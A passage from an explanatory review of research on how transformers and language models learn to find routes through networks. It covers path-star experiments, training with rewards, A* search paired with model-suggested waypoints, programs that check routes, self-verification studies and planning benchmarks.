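Too little training causes a different error. Dai and colleagues gave a model prompts that listed some of the edges in a ten-node network and asked for a path that used only those edges. Early in training, the model's paths often used edges that were in the full network but not in the prompt, an error the researchers call path reuse.

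The model eventually learned to follow the prompt when trained on 20% of the roughly four million possible examples. When trained on 0.1%, it kept using missing edges no matter how long training continued, even though its loss, the usual measure of prediction error, kept falling. A developer who watches only the loss would not notice either problem, but could find both by checking a sample of routes against the network during training.

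### Rewards instead of examples

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team as *ALPINE*, compares supervised training on example routes with reinforcement learning, which rewards routes that the model produces itself. The researchers first trained a small transformer on routes for about a fifth of the connected pairs of nodes in a 100-node network. They then continued training it in several ways and tested it on the other pairs.

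More supervised training on the same routes made the model steadily worse on new pairs of start and end points, while training with policy gradient, the basic method behind most reinforcement learning for language models, made it better. Wang and colleagues prove that if a valid route earns 1 and an invalid route earns 0, policy gradient is equivalent to supervised training on the valid routes the model itself generates. Its advantage comes from exploration, since the model sometimes finds valid routes that were not among the original examples.

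But the model also ended up producing only one route for each pair of nodes, and further training after that lowered its accuracy on new pairs. A penalty for moving too far from the original model preserved the variety of routes but limited the improvement.

Q-learning, a method better known from game-playing programs, did better with the right reward. The model learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each possible next node. When only a complete valid route earned a reward, accuracy collapsed to almost zero. It rose well above that of policy gradient on new pairs when the model earned 1 for reaching the destination and lost 1 for every invalid edge. The theory predicts that the score of each next node other than the destination then approaches

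$$\text{score}(k) = A_{\text{current},\,k} + R_{\text{destination},\,k} - 1,$$

where $A$ is 1 if the edge exists, $R$ is 1 if the destination can be reached from $k$, and both are 0 otherwise. In the earlier example with A, B, C and D, C is worth 1 because it leads to D, and B is worth 1 because it leads to C. From A, B therefore scores 1 and C scores 0, so the tie disappears. Q-learning joins the two routes by passing the value of the destination back one step at a time.

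The proof assumes that the model keeps trying every combination of destination, current node and next node. A network of 100 nodes has a million of these. A network the size of Manhattan's street grid would have about 96 billion if every intersection were a possible next node, so the model would have to generalize from a small share of them.

This reward also doesn't prevent loops, because it doesn't penalize longer routes. On two-way streets, the driver can reach the destination from almost every neighbouring corner, including the one they just left, and all of these corners would get the same score. A small penalty for each step would favour shorter routes.

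Dai and colleagues tested whether further training could restore skipped nodes. They took a model whose accuracy had fallen from 85% after one round of training to 68% after six. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised accuracy by up to about 30 percentage points, and supervised fine-tuning raised it by up to about 20. Supervised fine-tuning sometimes made the model with six rounds of training worse. PPO had an advantage in this comparison, however, because its reward showed which edges exist, while supervised fine-tuning supplied only a limited set of routes.

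### From small models to chatbots

Most of these models have a few layers or at most 1.5 billion parameters, and each was trained only on routes through one network. They also write the route immediately, without reasoning or checking it first. Their exact failure rates therefore can't be applied to current chatbots, and the experiments provide little evidence about a model's ability to search a network it wasn't trained on.

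Some evidence suggests that the same problems occur in ordinary language. Dai and colleagues built a network of 500 people joined by relationships such as friend or coworker, and had Gemini turn paths through it into short stories. Models trained on the stories also left out people who should have come in between, though they left out the fewest people early in training. Vafa and colleagues used seating puzzles to adapt their compression test to general-purpose models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it treated them consistently only 21% of the time.

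Xia and colleagues trained a general-purpose language model on routes through one city, and report that it lost its general language abilities in the process.

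## Theory and training experiments on searching an unfamiliar network

A model trained on routes through one city can learn in advance which streets lead towards which places. But when a network first appears in the prompt, the model has to use the list of edges to work out where each branch goes. The right first step may depend on an edge many steps away, yet a model that answers directly has to write the first step before any of the others.

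Breadth-first search can run for as many rounds as the network requires before it returns a route. But a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token because it has a fixed number of layers. Unless the model writes out its reasoning first, it has to complete the search for the first step in one pass through those layers. Researchers have studied whether transformers can do this and whether training teaches them to, mostly using small models trained from scratch.

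### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the path-star task, a network of arms around a center, to need only one real decision, which is which arm to follow from the center. For example, a model might have to find a path from 7 to 8 when the prompt lists the one-way edges 1→8, 7→2, 5→1, 9→4, 7→5 and 2→9. Two arms leave node 7, 7–2–9–4 and 7–5–1–8, and the second is the answer because it ends at 8.

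In standard training, the model predicts each node of the answer from the prompt and the correct nodes before it. The example therefore contains three predictions.

| Correct nodes so far | Node to predict | What the model needs to find |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | The arm that ends at 8 |
| 7, 5 | 1 | The edge that starts at 5 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | The edge that starts at 1 |

A single lookup in the edge list is enough to predict 1 and 8. Models learn this lookup quickly, and after that only the prediction of 5 can help train them to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. When the model later has to answer without being given the correct nodes, it picks 2 or 5 at random and copies the rest of that arm. With $d$ arms, it is right with probability $1/d$. A wrong guess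 gives 7–2–9–4, which uses only valid edges but ends in the wrong place.

The task is easy to solve by working backward from 8. Only one edge leads into 8, from 1, and only one leads into 1, from 5. But a model that has learned only some of these backward lookups guesses the first node no better than a model that has learned none, so training doesn't reward partial progress. If the model has $c$ candidate operations for each of $l$ lookups, only one of the $c^l$ combinations works. With ten candidates and four lookups, that is one in 10,000. Under simplifying assumptions, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that when the first node is the only training signal, the time needed to learn to predict it grows exponentially with the number of lookups.

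The researchers trained three models on 200,000 star-shaped graphs with randomly numbered nodes: a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The models fitted the training examples perfectly. On new stars of the same shape, their accuracy was about $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of arms, or roughly 50% with two arms and 10% with ten. To check for the shortcut, the researchers chose the first step at random and let the models continue. In most settings, the models followed the chosen arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

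### Reversed routes and longer predictions

One remedy was to train the models to write the route backwards, from the goal to the start. This greatly raised accuracy, even for models trained from scratch, because the model could then find each node of a star's arm with a single lookup. It would help less in a street network, where several streets lead into most junctions, so the model would also have to choose between streets when working backwards.

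Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the correct nodes in the training input with a meaningless token, so that the model had to predict the whole route from the prompt. In most cases the models could not learn to do this, even on the training examples. They succeeded on some of the easier star graphs, where they learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that they had learned to trace the route backward from the goal.

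A milder change keeps the correct nodes but trains the model to predict several nodes ahead, as Zhong and colleagues did with memorized networks. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on stars with two arms of five nodes. Models trained to predict only the next node stayed at 50% accuracy no matter how much data they had. Models trained to predict one extra node reached 100% with 500,000 training examples, although they still wrote one node at a time when tested.

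Huang and colleagues explain the improvement with a proof for a simplified two-layer transformer and a star-shaped network with two arms of three nodes each. Training the model to predict the node after next teaches one layer to find the goal, and the other layer then learns to look up the node before the goal. They saw the same backward pattern in an eight-layer transformer on stars with five arms.

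They also tested binary trees, in which the route branches at every step and copying isn't enough. Ordinary next-node training improved on these trees with more data and larger models, though predicting further ahead still did better in most settings. The complete failure on stars is therefore partly due to their unusual structure.

Predicting several tokens doesn't always work either. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that multi-token prediction failed on stars with five arms of length five. Of the methods it compared, only training the model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear reached perfect accuracy. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that training a model to predict its own next internal state succeeded on every star size tested.

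### Is the path-star task a fair test?

Arvid Frydenlund disputes the claim that the failure reveals a basic flaw in next-token training. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) found that part of the problem came from how the prompt represented the network. An encoder-only model, which processes each token using the tokens before and after it, could solve the task consistently in some settings.

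Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then used small changes to make the task learnable for ordinary language models with standard training. In their original form, stars with as few as nine nodes remained unlearnable. The changes that worked included hiding some of the correct nodes during training, mixing arms of different lengths, and asking for the arm that contains any given node instead of always specifying the arm's last node.

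These changes all give the model easier versions of the problem to learn from. In the example, finding the arm that contains 1 takes one backward lookup, and finding the arm that contains 8 takes two. A model that has learned the shorter search only needs to add one more lookup. Several of the successful versions still allowed the shortcut, so blocking it was not essential.

In another experiment, the model first had to write down each arm's first node paired with its last node. This requires following each arm but not choosing between them, yet the models learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an arm, not planning. The distinction matters less for route accuracy, because the model has to know where an arm ends before it can choose the right one.

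None of these methods kept working as the stars gained more or longer arms, and the largest stars in the experiments had five arms or 15 nodes per arm. The results refute the claim that next-token training cannot teach the task at all, but they don't show that it can teach a model to search networks of useful size.

### Which training networks teach a model to search

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues, 2024) used more varied networks. Each model received a start, a goal and a network with one-way edges and no cycles, and had to give only the next node on a path to the goal. The researchers generated new examples throughout training, so the supply of training data was unlimited. They compared three sets of training networks with up to 41 nodes.

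| Training networks | How the researchers made them | Result on new networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Edges placed at random | Low accuracy at larger lookaheads, even 5 |
| Stars | Varying numbers and lengths of arms | Reasonable on balanced networks, worse on random ones |
| Balanced | Every lookahead up to 20 equally common, with shortcuts removed | Nearly perfect on all three kinds |

Random networks rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead, so a model trained on them gets too few hard examples. A transformer with only six layers can learn to search when it is trained on a balanced set that covers the whole range of lookaheads. A model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 steps could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing larger.

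To find out how the successful models worked, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights, which control how much information passes from one token to another, and measured the effect on the answer. They found that the models store a record of the nodes reachable from each node, and that each layer merges these records. In the path A→B→C→D→E, for example, A's record contains B after one layer, and C's contains D. The second layer merges B's record into A's, adding C, and D's record into C's, adding E. The third merges C's record into A's, which then includes every node up to E. The distance covered doubles with each added layer, from one step to two to four.

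This method accounted for almost all the answers they examined from the trained models, and they did not find it in an untrained one. But the trained models often merged smaller records than they could have. Their training did not require the largest possible merges, which may be why the models failed on lookaheads above 14.

Since the distance can double with each layer, a transformer doesn't need many layers to see far ahead. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that for any $k \geq 3$, a transformer with $k$ layers can check before each move whether a step leads to the goal within a total distance of

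$$1 + 2^{k-3}.$$

Ten layers are enough for 129 steps. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

Training examples can also be too hard. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can tell which nodes are connected in networks with a diameter of up to $3^L$. The model learns a correct method if most training networks are within that limit, but if most are beyond it, the model learns to use the number of edges each node has to judge whether nodes are connected. Wang and colleagues suspected that chat models use a similar shortcut.

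### Larger networks and larger models

Saparov and colleagues trained 14 copies of an eight-layer model for each maximum network size, with different random starting weights and 236 million examples per copy. As the maximum size increased, the share of copies that learned even the training task fell quickly, almost to zero.

Larger models did not solve the problem. On networks of up to 31 nodes, they reached an intermediate level of performance sooner, but a model's size had no clear relation to the amount of training it needed to learn the task fully. The researchers conclude that scaling up transformers will not by itself produce reliable search, though they say much larger models might behave differently. The models they tested were tiny by commercial standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

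In another experiment, the model could write out a depth-first search, predicting the next node to visit from the network and the search so far. Three layers were enough to learn this at every network size tested, but learning still became harder as the networks grew. On networks of up to 35 nodes, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation in total. Splitting each step into choosing a visited node and then choosing one of its unvisited neighbours gave similar results.

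Writing out the search makes each decision much simpler, because the model only has to find the edges that leave the current node and check which of them lead to unvisited nodes. Ma and Sojoudi show how two layers can do this. One part of the model gives every neighbour a high score, then cancels it for those the search has visited. Another part gives a lower score to the node the search came from. The model therefore moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one, and otherwise goes back to the node it came from.

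They prove that training can produce this behaviour and that it carries over to new networks of the same size. In an experiment with 16-node networks, the trained model eventually chose a correct next step in all 64,325 test positions, including those in networks with cycles. The proof is narrow in that it assumes the first layer is fixed in advance and only the second is trained, on many renumbered copies of one network. Saparov and colleagues trained whole models on varied networks, which may explain why learning was harder in their experiments.

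### Shortest paths by closeness to the goal

A transformer can also find short routes without recording which nodes lead where. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on about a million shortest-path problems in connected networks of 3 to 10 nodes with two-way edges. The two-layer model wrote the whole path directly, and on networks outside the training set it gave a shortest path 99.42% of the time. One-layer models could not learn the task.

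Inside the model, edges that are close together in the network had similar representations. Cohen and colleagues compared these with a standard way of giving the edges coordinates. It treats every edge as a point and links two points if the edges share a node, as A–C and C–D share the stop C in the tram network. It then builds a table with an entry for each pair of edges $i$ and $j$,

$$\bar{L}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i = j, \\ -1/\sqrt{n_i n_j} & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ share a node}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

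where $n_i$ is the number of other edges that share a node with edge $i$. The eigenvectors of this table with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues supply the coordinates, and they place well-connected edges near one another. The model's representations correlated strongly with these coordinates. When it chose the next node, it attended mostly to the edges at its current node and those at the goal.

The researchers turned this into an ordinary program that always takes the edge with coordinates closest to those of the goal's edges. It found a shortest path 99.32% of the time. This is similar to the model's score, which supports their explanation, but the program and the model could still fail on different questions.

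Most of the model's difficult cases were networks with several routes of nearly the same length. It gave some probability to the slightly longer ones, so some of its errors would still be valid routes. It also attended less to the edge it had just used, which Cohen and colleagues interpret as a way to avoid going straight back.

Standard training failed on the path-star task with networks of about the same size, so size alone can't explain the difference in results. The questions in *Spectral Journey* included many short paths, and the model learned single-edge paths before longer ones. This fits Frydenlund's argument that models need easier versions of a problem. However, choosing the closest edge is only an approximation, and results on 10-node networks give little indication of how often it would fail in a city.

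### Training on searches that include dead ends

Two 2024 studies tested whether models plan better if their training examples show the search as well as the solution. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues) recorded how the A\* algorithm searched mazes and Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Each line of the record either adds a position to the list of places to explore or marks it as explored, and gives the number of moves so far and the estimated number left to reach the goal. The record includes dead ends and finishes with the final route.

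In the mazes, models trained on these records did much better with little training data than models trained only on the routes. They also outperformed route-only models that were 5 to 10 times larger and trained on 10 times as many examples. As the mazes grew, the route-only models' performance dropped rapidly, while the models trained on records stayed comparatively accurate. In one version of the test, the models trained on records reproduced records thousands of tokens long with no wrong tokens for more than 90% of new mazes. Long answers therefore don't have to accumulate errors if each token follows clearly from the previous ones.

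The comparison across maze sizes gave a model credit for a maze if any of its 64 attempts produced an optimal route. A user who asks for directions once would see more failures.

For Sokoban, Lehnert and colleagues had the model write 32 searches for each training puzzle, kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal solution, and trained the model on those searches. After three rounds, the model, which they call Searchformer, solved 93.7% of 200 new puzzles optimally. On those it solved optimally, its searches were on average 26.8% shorter than those of the A\* program it had learned from. A model of the same size trained only on solutions scored 86.8%, and a solution-only model about 17 times larger scored 92.2%, so training on searches helped much less here than in the mazes.

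*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found a larger benefit in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Countdown has no routes, but the player must also try combinations and abandon those that fail. The researchers trained one model on 500,000 searches by 12 simple strategies and another on only the optimal solutions to the same problems. Only about 57% of the searches reached the target, yet the model trained on them scored 51.27% on new problems, compared with 25.73% for the other model. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the model trained on searches solved 36% of the problems that the original strategies had failed to solve.

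*On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) compared two kinds of written search for shortest paths. Small models learned long searches with backtracking more easily than efficient searches that reused earlier results.

### Larger grids than in training

In *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a text gridworld to test whether written search helps on maps larger than any in training. They fine-tuned a language model on 50,000 grids of up to 10×10 cells and tested it on 3,000 grids of up to 20×20. The prompt listed the obstacles, and each grid had exactly one valid path.

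The researchers compared several kinds of text for the model to write before the route. In ordinary chain of thought, the model wrote only the positions and moves along the path. In a "cognitive map", it listed the possible moves from each cell and where they led. Once this search connected the start and the goal, it traced the path. Some versions also marked dead ends. The models either gave the whole route at once or moved step by step, with a report of their position and the open directions after every move. The table shows results for the versions that built the map from the goal.

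| Text before the route | Whole route correct | Reached the goal step by step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 32.1% |
| Chain of thought | 26.5% | 28.7% |
| Map without marked dead ends | 76.5% | 72.4% |
| Map with marked dead ends | 70.5% | 88.5% |

Chain of thought helped little because the model had to find the path before writing it out. With the map, it could explore the alternatives before choosing a path. Maps built from the start did worse when the model had to give the whole route, at 61.8% without marked dead ends and 58.5% with them.

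The test set covered all sizes up to 20×20, so these averages probably include grids no larger than those in training. Success fell on harder grids, with the map versions solving a little over 20% when the prompts reached 1,200 tokens, about twice the longest in training.

Kim and colleagues also trained a model to explore step by step with depth-first search. It reached the goal in 94.5% of grids, more than any map version, but the number of moves it made grew with the square of the shortest path's length. A model that explores by moving has to walk back from each dead end, whereas a model that searches in text can abandon a dead end using only a few tokens.

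Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o and o1 all failed to produce useful maps when shown up to four examples of them in the prompt. But o1 solved up to 38% of grids when the examples contained only routes, perhaps because it already searched in its hidden reasoning.

### Learning to search from rewards

The path-star failure applies most directly to chat models, which choose the first step without first writing out a search. Training models to predict further ahead has not removed that limit. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained V3 with a form of multi-token prediction, yet V3 still failed well before R1 in DeepRD.

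The studies of written search are closer to what reasoning models do, but reasoning models learn largely from rewards for correct answers, not by copying recorded searches. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove that a simple one-layer transformer can learn to write out a path through a network node by node, even if only its final answer earns a reward. Training must include enough problems with short paths, because otherwise the model almost never earns a reward and learning becomes infeasible. A model trained this way can then follow longer paths than it saw in training.

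A model that has learned to search this way must still find the right edge at every step, and Saparov and colleagues found that written search also became harder to learn in larger networks. This is consistent with the collapse in reasoning models' performance at high lookaheads, though the edges that R1 overlooked are more direct evidence about the cause.

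## Trials that pair the model with a search algorithm, a map service or a checker

A model that searches for a route by writing out its search can overlook an edge or invent one. Because a short program that reads the same map makes neither error, researchers have divided the work between the two in several ways.

| What the model does | What the program does | What this guarantees |
|---|---|---|
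| Suggests places to pass through | Searches the map | A valid route if one exists, though not always the shortest |
| Turns a request into a query | Finds a route for the query | A valid route for the query, which may not be what the user meant |
| Writes a search program | Runs it on the map | Valid routes if the code is correct |
| Plans the whole route | Checks every edge | No invalid route reaches the user, but there may be no route at all |

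Each guarantee depends on the accuracy of the map and, when the model writes the search program, on the code. A bug can spoil every route, but a developer can first test the program on networks with known answers. There is little evidence on how well model-written programs work for routes. In GraphArena, writing and running a program lowered GPT-4o's rate of impossible answers on large graphs but raised it on small ones. A program that reads the network from a file would at least avoid errors in copying it from the prompt.

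### How A\* finds a route

A\* improves on Dijkstra's algorithm by estimating how far each stop is from the goal. For every stop $n$ it has found, it adds the best travel time so far, $g(n)$, to an estimate of the time remaining, $h(n)$:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n).$$

The search algorithm then expands the stop with the lowest total, which means it looks up that stop's neighbours and scores them. The search ends when the goal has the lowest total. The route it finds is the shortest if the estimates are never higher than the true remaining times.

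Suppose straight-line distances in the seven-stop tram network give estimated travel times to G of 10 minutes from B, 7 from C, 5 from D, 5 from E and 2 from F. The search from A to G then runs as follows.

| Stop expanded | Scores of the stops it leads to |
|---|---|
| A | B: 3 + 10 = 13, C: 2 + 7 = 9 |
| C | D: 5 + 5 = 10, E: 8 + 5 = 13 |
| D | F: 9 + 2 = 11 |
| F | G: 11 + 0 = 11 |

G now has the lowest score, and tracing back gives the route A–C–D–F–G. A\* never expanded B or E. Dijkstra's algorithm would have expanded both, because they are closer to A than G is.

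### Waypoints from a language model

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-A\**, had a model look at the map and suggest a list of waypoints. Their program adds the estimated distance to the next waypoint to each score:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n, \text{goal}) + h(n, \text{waypoint}).$$

When the search reaches a waypoint, the next one on the list takes its place and the program recalculates the scores.

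Suppose the tram network also had a branch line from B through H to a terminus, J, and the model wrongly suggested J as a waypoint. The extra term gives priority to stops near J, so the search might expand B and H before turning back to C, which wastes two lookups. The mistake can't put a false connection into the route, because the waypoint affects only the order in which the program examines stops, and the program takes every next stop from the map's list of neighbours.

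A waypoint can still make the route longer. The extra term may raise the score of a stop on the shortest route so much that the search reaches the goal by another route first.

The tests covered 1,000 pairs of starts and goals on 100 maps with straight barriers. Working alone, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B gave valid paths 8% to 16% of the time. Paired with A\*, they gave valid paths every time, as A\* does without a model. In the best setting, the paired search used 44.59% of the operations that A\* needed alone, and its paths were about 2.5% longer than the shortest possible. The paper's text calls this a reduction of 44.59%, but by its own definition the figure is the share that remained, so the reduction was about 55%. In the worst setting, the paired search used 85% of the operations.

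A simpler change to A\* did almost as well without a language model. It multiplies the algorithm's estimate of the remaining distance by a weight that starts at 2 and shrinks during the search. This version used 61% as many operations as standard A\*, which was less than three of the six settings with a model used. Its paths were 0.24% longer than the shortest.

Waypoints are harder to suggest when the network has no geography. In a computer network, for example, an edge might represent a delay or a price, so there are no straight-line distances to guide either A\* or the model. Alabbasi, Ghourab and Alhussein (2026), in *LLM-Aided A\* Search in Non-Geometric Network Graphs*, replaced them with distances to a set of landmarks $L$. The program works out the true distance $\delta$ from each landmark to every node in advance, and then estimates

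$$h(n, d) = \max_{\ell \in L} \left| \delta(n, \ell) - \delta(d, \ell) \right|.$$

In the tram network, D is 5 minutes from A and G is 11 minutes from A, so D and G must be at least 6 minutes apart. This estimate can never be higher than the true travel time.

One trial tested GPT-4.1 on artificial networks and pieces of real road networks with 500 to 2,000 nodes, counting every edge as one step. On road networks of 1,000 nodes, A\* alone expanded 76.4 nodes on average. Adding waypoints from GPT-4.1 reduced this by 15% when the prompt contained only the list of connections and by 49% when it also included landmark estimates. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only when the prompt left out the estimates.

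When the prompt included the estimates, the routes were on average 0.34 to 0.66 edges longer than the shortest route. Greedy search, which always expands the node that seems closest to the goal, saved a similar amount of work but added 3.92 edges. On the 1,000-node networks, eight waypoints cut the number of expanded nodes by 52%, but twelve cut it by only 17%.

A saving of 49% here means about 37 fewer lookups. Alabbasi and colleagues did not measure running time, but a call to GPT-4.1 almost certainly takes longer than 37 lookups. To be worthwhile, the method would have to save far more work on larger networks, but the prompt also grows with the network because it lists every connection. They observed that poor waypoints mostly added search effort and did little harm to the route, though they have not yet proved a limit on how much longer a route can get.

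### Requests with preferences

A language model is more useful when the request is too vague for a routing engine, which needs specific places in a specific order. For example, a tourist might want to see a museum and then a park, eat at a well-known restaurant, and be back at the hotel by 7 p.m.

In *LLMAP*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025) use the model only to read such a request and extract the types of places, any required order, the deadline, and how much the user cares about quality compared with distance. A program then gets ratings, locations and opening hours from a map service. For each permitted order of errands, it builds a network of candidate places, finds the best route with Dijkstra's algorithm, and rejects the route if it misses the deadline or reaches a place when it is closed.

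GPT-4o wrote the test's 1,000 requests for trips in 27 cities from known requirements. The researchers also had small open models plan the trips themselves, with ten candidates for each type of place. Between 20% and 97% of those plans broke the opening-hours rule, and 2% to 56% broke the required order. *LLMAP*'s routes broke neither rule. Larger models such as GPT-4o only parsed requests, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have planned.

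Routes can follow these rules even when the model has misread the request. Phi-3-mini extracted the required order poorly, with an F1 score of 27%, yet its routes had no order violations. They also covered only 48% of the errands, and an errand that is left out can't be in the wrong order.

The larger models had more trouble with deadlines and preferences. GPT-4o extracted 98% to 99% of deadlines correctly, depending on the prompt, while the reasoning model o1 extracted 90%. When a request implied how much the user cared about quality, the models could usually tell low, medium and high apart but not finer differences. In one request, "quickly" described how soon the user wanted to find a place, but the model took it as a preference for a short route. Models also sometimes took "the supermarket and the library" to mean that the stops had to be visited in that order.

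### Programs that check the model's route

A program can check a 20-step route by looking up each step in the map and comparing the route's start and end with the request. Deciding what to do when a route fails is harder.

In *Thinking While Driving*, Tan and Fan (2025) built a traffic simulation in which a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters chose routes for up to 40 cars. The prompt described a network of 12 intersections and 20 two-way roads and listed the congested roads. A program discarded any route with a nonexistent road or a formatting error. The car then kept to its earlier route or queried the model again.

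A car that has just set out has no earlier route to fall back on, so the model has to be queried again. A route from A\* would be a safer fallback because it is always valid. The trial demonstrates a way to keep cars from being sent along invalid edges, but the paper doesn't report how many routes were discarded, so it doesn't show how often the model produced such edges.

With 40 cars, journeys averaged 35.8 seconds with the model and 48.5 seconds with A\*. But the A\* cars planned by distance alone, without information about congestion. An ordinary algorithm with the model's traffic data might have avoided the jams just as well.

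Checking is less useful if the model can't correct the errors it finds. In *Constraint-aware path planning from natural language instructions using large language models*, Shim and Wei (2026) asked GPT-4-Turbo for tours that visit every city once and return to the start, sometimes spread over several days. The traveller can go directly from any city to any other, so no leg of a tour can be invalid. A tour fails if it omits a city, repeats one or begins in the wrong place.

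For familiar types of tour, the system has a template with constraints that it can check mathematically. For unfamiliar ones, the model writes the constraints and checks its own answer against them. If a tour breaks a constraint, the system sends that constraint to the model and prompts it to revise the tour. Over 800 runs, this raised the share of valid tours from 85.63% to 95.38%. These figures combine the results of the mathematical checks and the model's own.

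Beyond 15 to 20 cities, most models struggled, often omitting or repeating stops. The system still detected the errors and notified the user, but the model could not reliably correct them. A short program could have repaired many of these tours by deleting repeat visits and inserting missing cities. Because every pair of cities is connected, these changes cannot create an invalid step, though they may make the tour longer than necessary. In a street network, the same repair would require a search.

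### Models that check their own work

A model that could check routes as reliably as a program would not need an outside checker. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared GPT-4's checks of its own answers with checks by a program. The tasks were the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), graph coloring, Blocksworld, and a version of Blocksworld with misleading names. After each failed check, GPT-4 received its earlier attempts and feedback on them, for up to 15 rounds. In another condition, GPT-4 answered the original question 15 times and a program picked any correct answer.

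| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks | Program checks | 15 separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% to 38% | 28% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 34% to 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% to 87% | 68% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 6% to 10% | 9% |

Graph coloring is the closest of these to checking a route, because the checker has to look up edges and compare the colors at their ends. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings, which explains why its own checks made the results worse. Its criticisms also cited many edges that did not exist. A model that invents an edge while checking a route could approve an invalid step.

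Detailed feedback from the program made little difference except in Blocksworld, and separate answers worked about as well as revisions in most tasks. If GPT-4 had the same 16% chance of solving every coloring problem, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 93% of the time. The actual figure was 40%, so GPT-4 must have had almost no chance of solving many of the problems, even with repeated attempts.

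Later work has found that self-checking can help. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave models the rules of the task and had them check a plan one action at a time, deciding whether each action was allowed and working out the state it led to. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 49.8% to 89.3%. A majority vote of five checks brought the results close to those with a perfect checker. The method also helped on Mini-grid, where a robot moves through rooms with keys, but on a harder delivery task accuracy rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%.

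The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since GPT-4's own checks also helped on Blocksworld in the earlier study. The newer prompts probably worked better because they broke the check into small lookups. A similar prompt for routes would have the model find each edge in the list of edges before accepting it. Nobody has tested this on long routes, and both studies used chat models.

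The closest evidence on newer reasoning models is *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 planning questions, with and without long reasoning. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about single actions, such as whether an action is allowed, and about where a plan fails, but helped little with questions about what can be reached at all. If the same holds for routes, a model would be better at checking a given route than at confirming that no route exists, which fits the false "no path" answers from R1 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

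When Huang and colleagues asked the models whether a proposed answer was valid, the models were right only about half the time. A probe of their internal activations was right 66% of the time, so the models had some information that they did not use. Seven of the eight models that could use files to record visited states and dead ends were no more accurate with the files than with ordinary reasoning.

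### Do models plan, or only help to plan?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked on their planning tasks. Accuracy fell further when they disguised the names of actions and objects, a change that does not affect a conventional planner. They take this as a sign that models retrieve plans similar to ones they have seen. They also doubt that a model can search for a plan, because it spends a fixed time on each token.

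In one proposed arrangement, the model suggests a plan, outside programs check it, and the model tries again using their criticism. Any plan that passes is correct by the checkers' rules, but the loop may end without finding one. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, accuracy reached 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on a delivery task. It reached only about 10% on disguised Blocksworld, because the model rarely suggested a plan worth correcting.

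Newer language models can plan, contrary to earlier claims. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, many far larger than those in earlier tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The best of three conventional planners solved 234, with 30 minutes per problem. Gemini still solved 231 when every name was replaced by random letters, so familiar words explain little of its success. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps.

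The objection about fixed time per token is also weaker against reasoning models, which can write more when a problem is harder. Gemini wrote more on the disguised problems, sometimes up to its limit.

The results varied greatly by task. In Transport, where vehicles deliver packages over a road network, Gemini solved 30 of 45 problems and the best planners solved 33. With the names disguised, Gemini solved 34. The planners did clearly better in Sokoban, by 22 to 15, and in a task about exploration rovers, by 34 to 16. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while the models needed large clusters of graphics processors.

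The two sides still agree that a model's plans need checking. Corrêa and colleagues ran every model's plans through a validation program and discarded the ones that failed. Without that step, a user could not tell Gemini's valid plans from its invalid ones. A conventional planner that runs out of time returns no plan, which is less dangerous than returning a wrong one.

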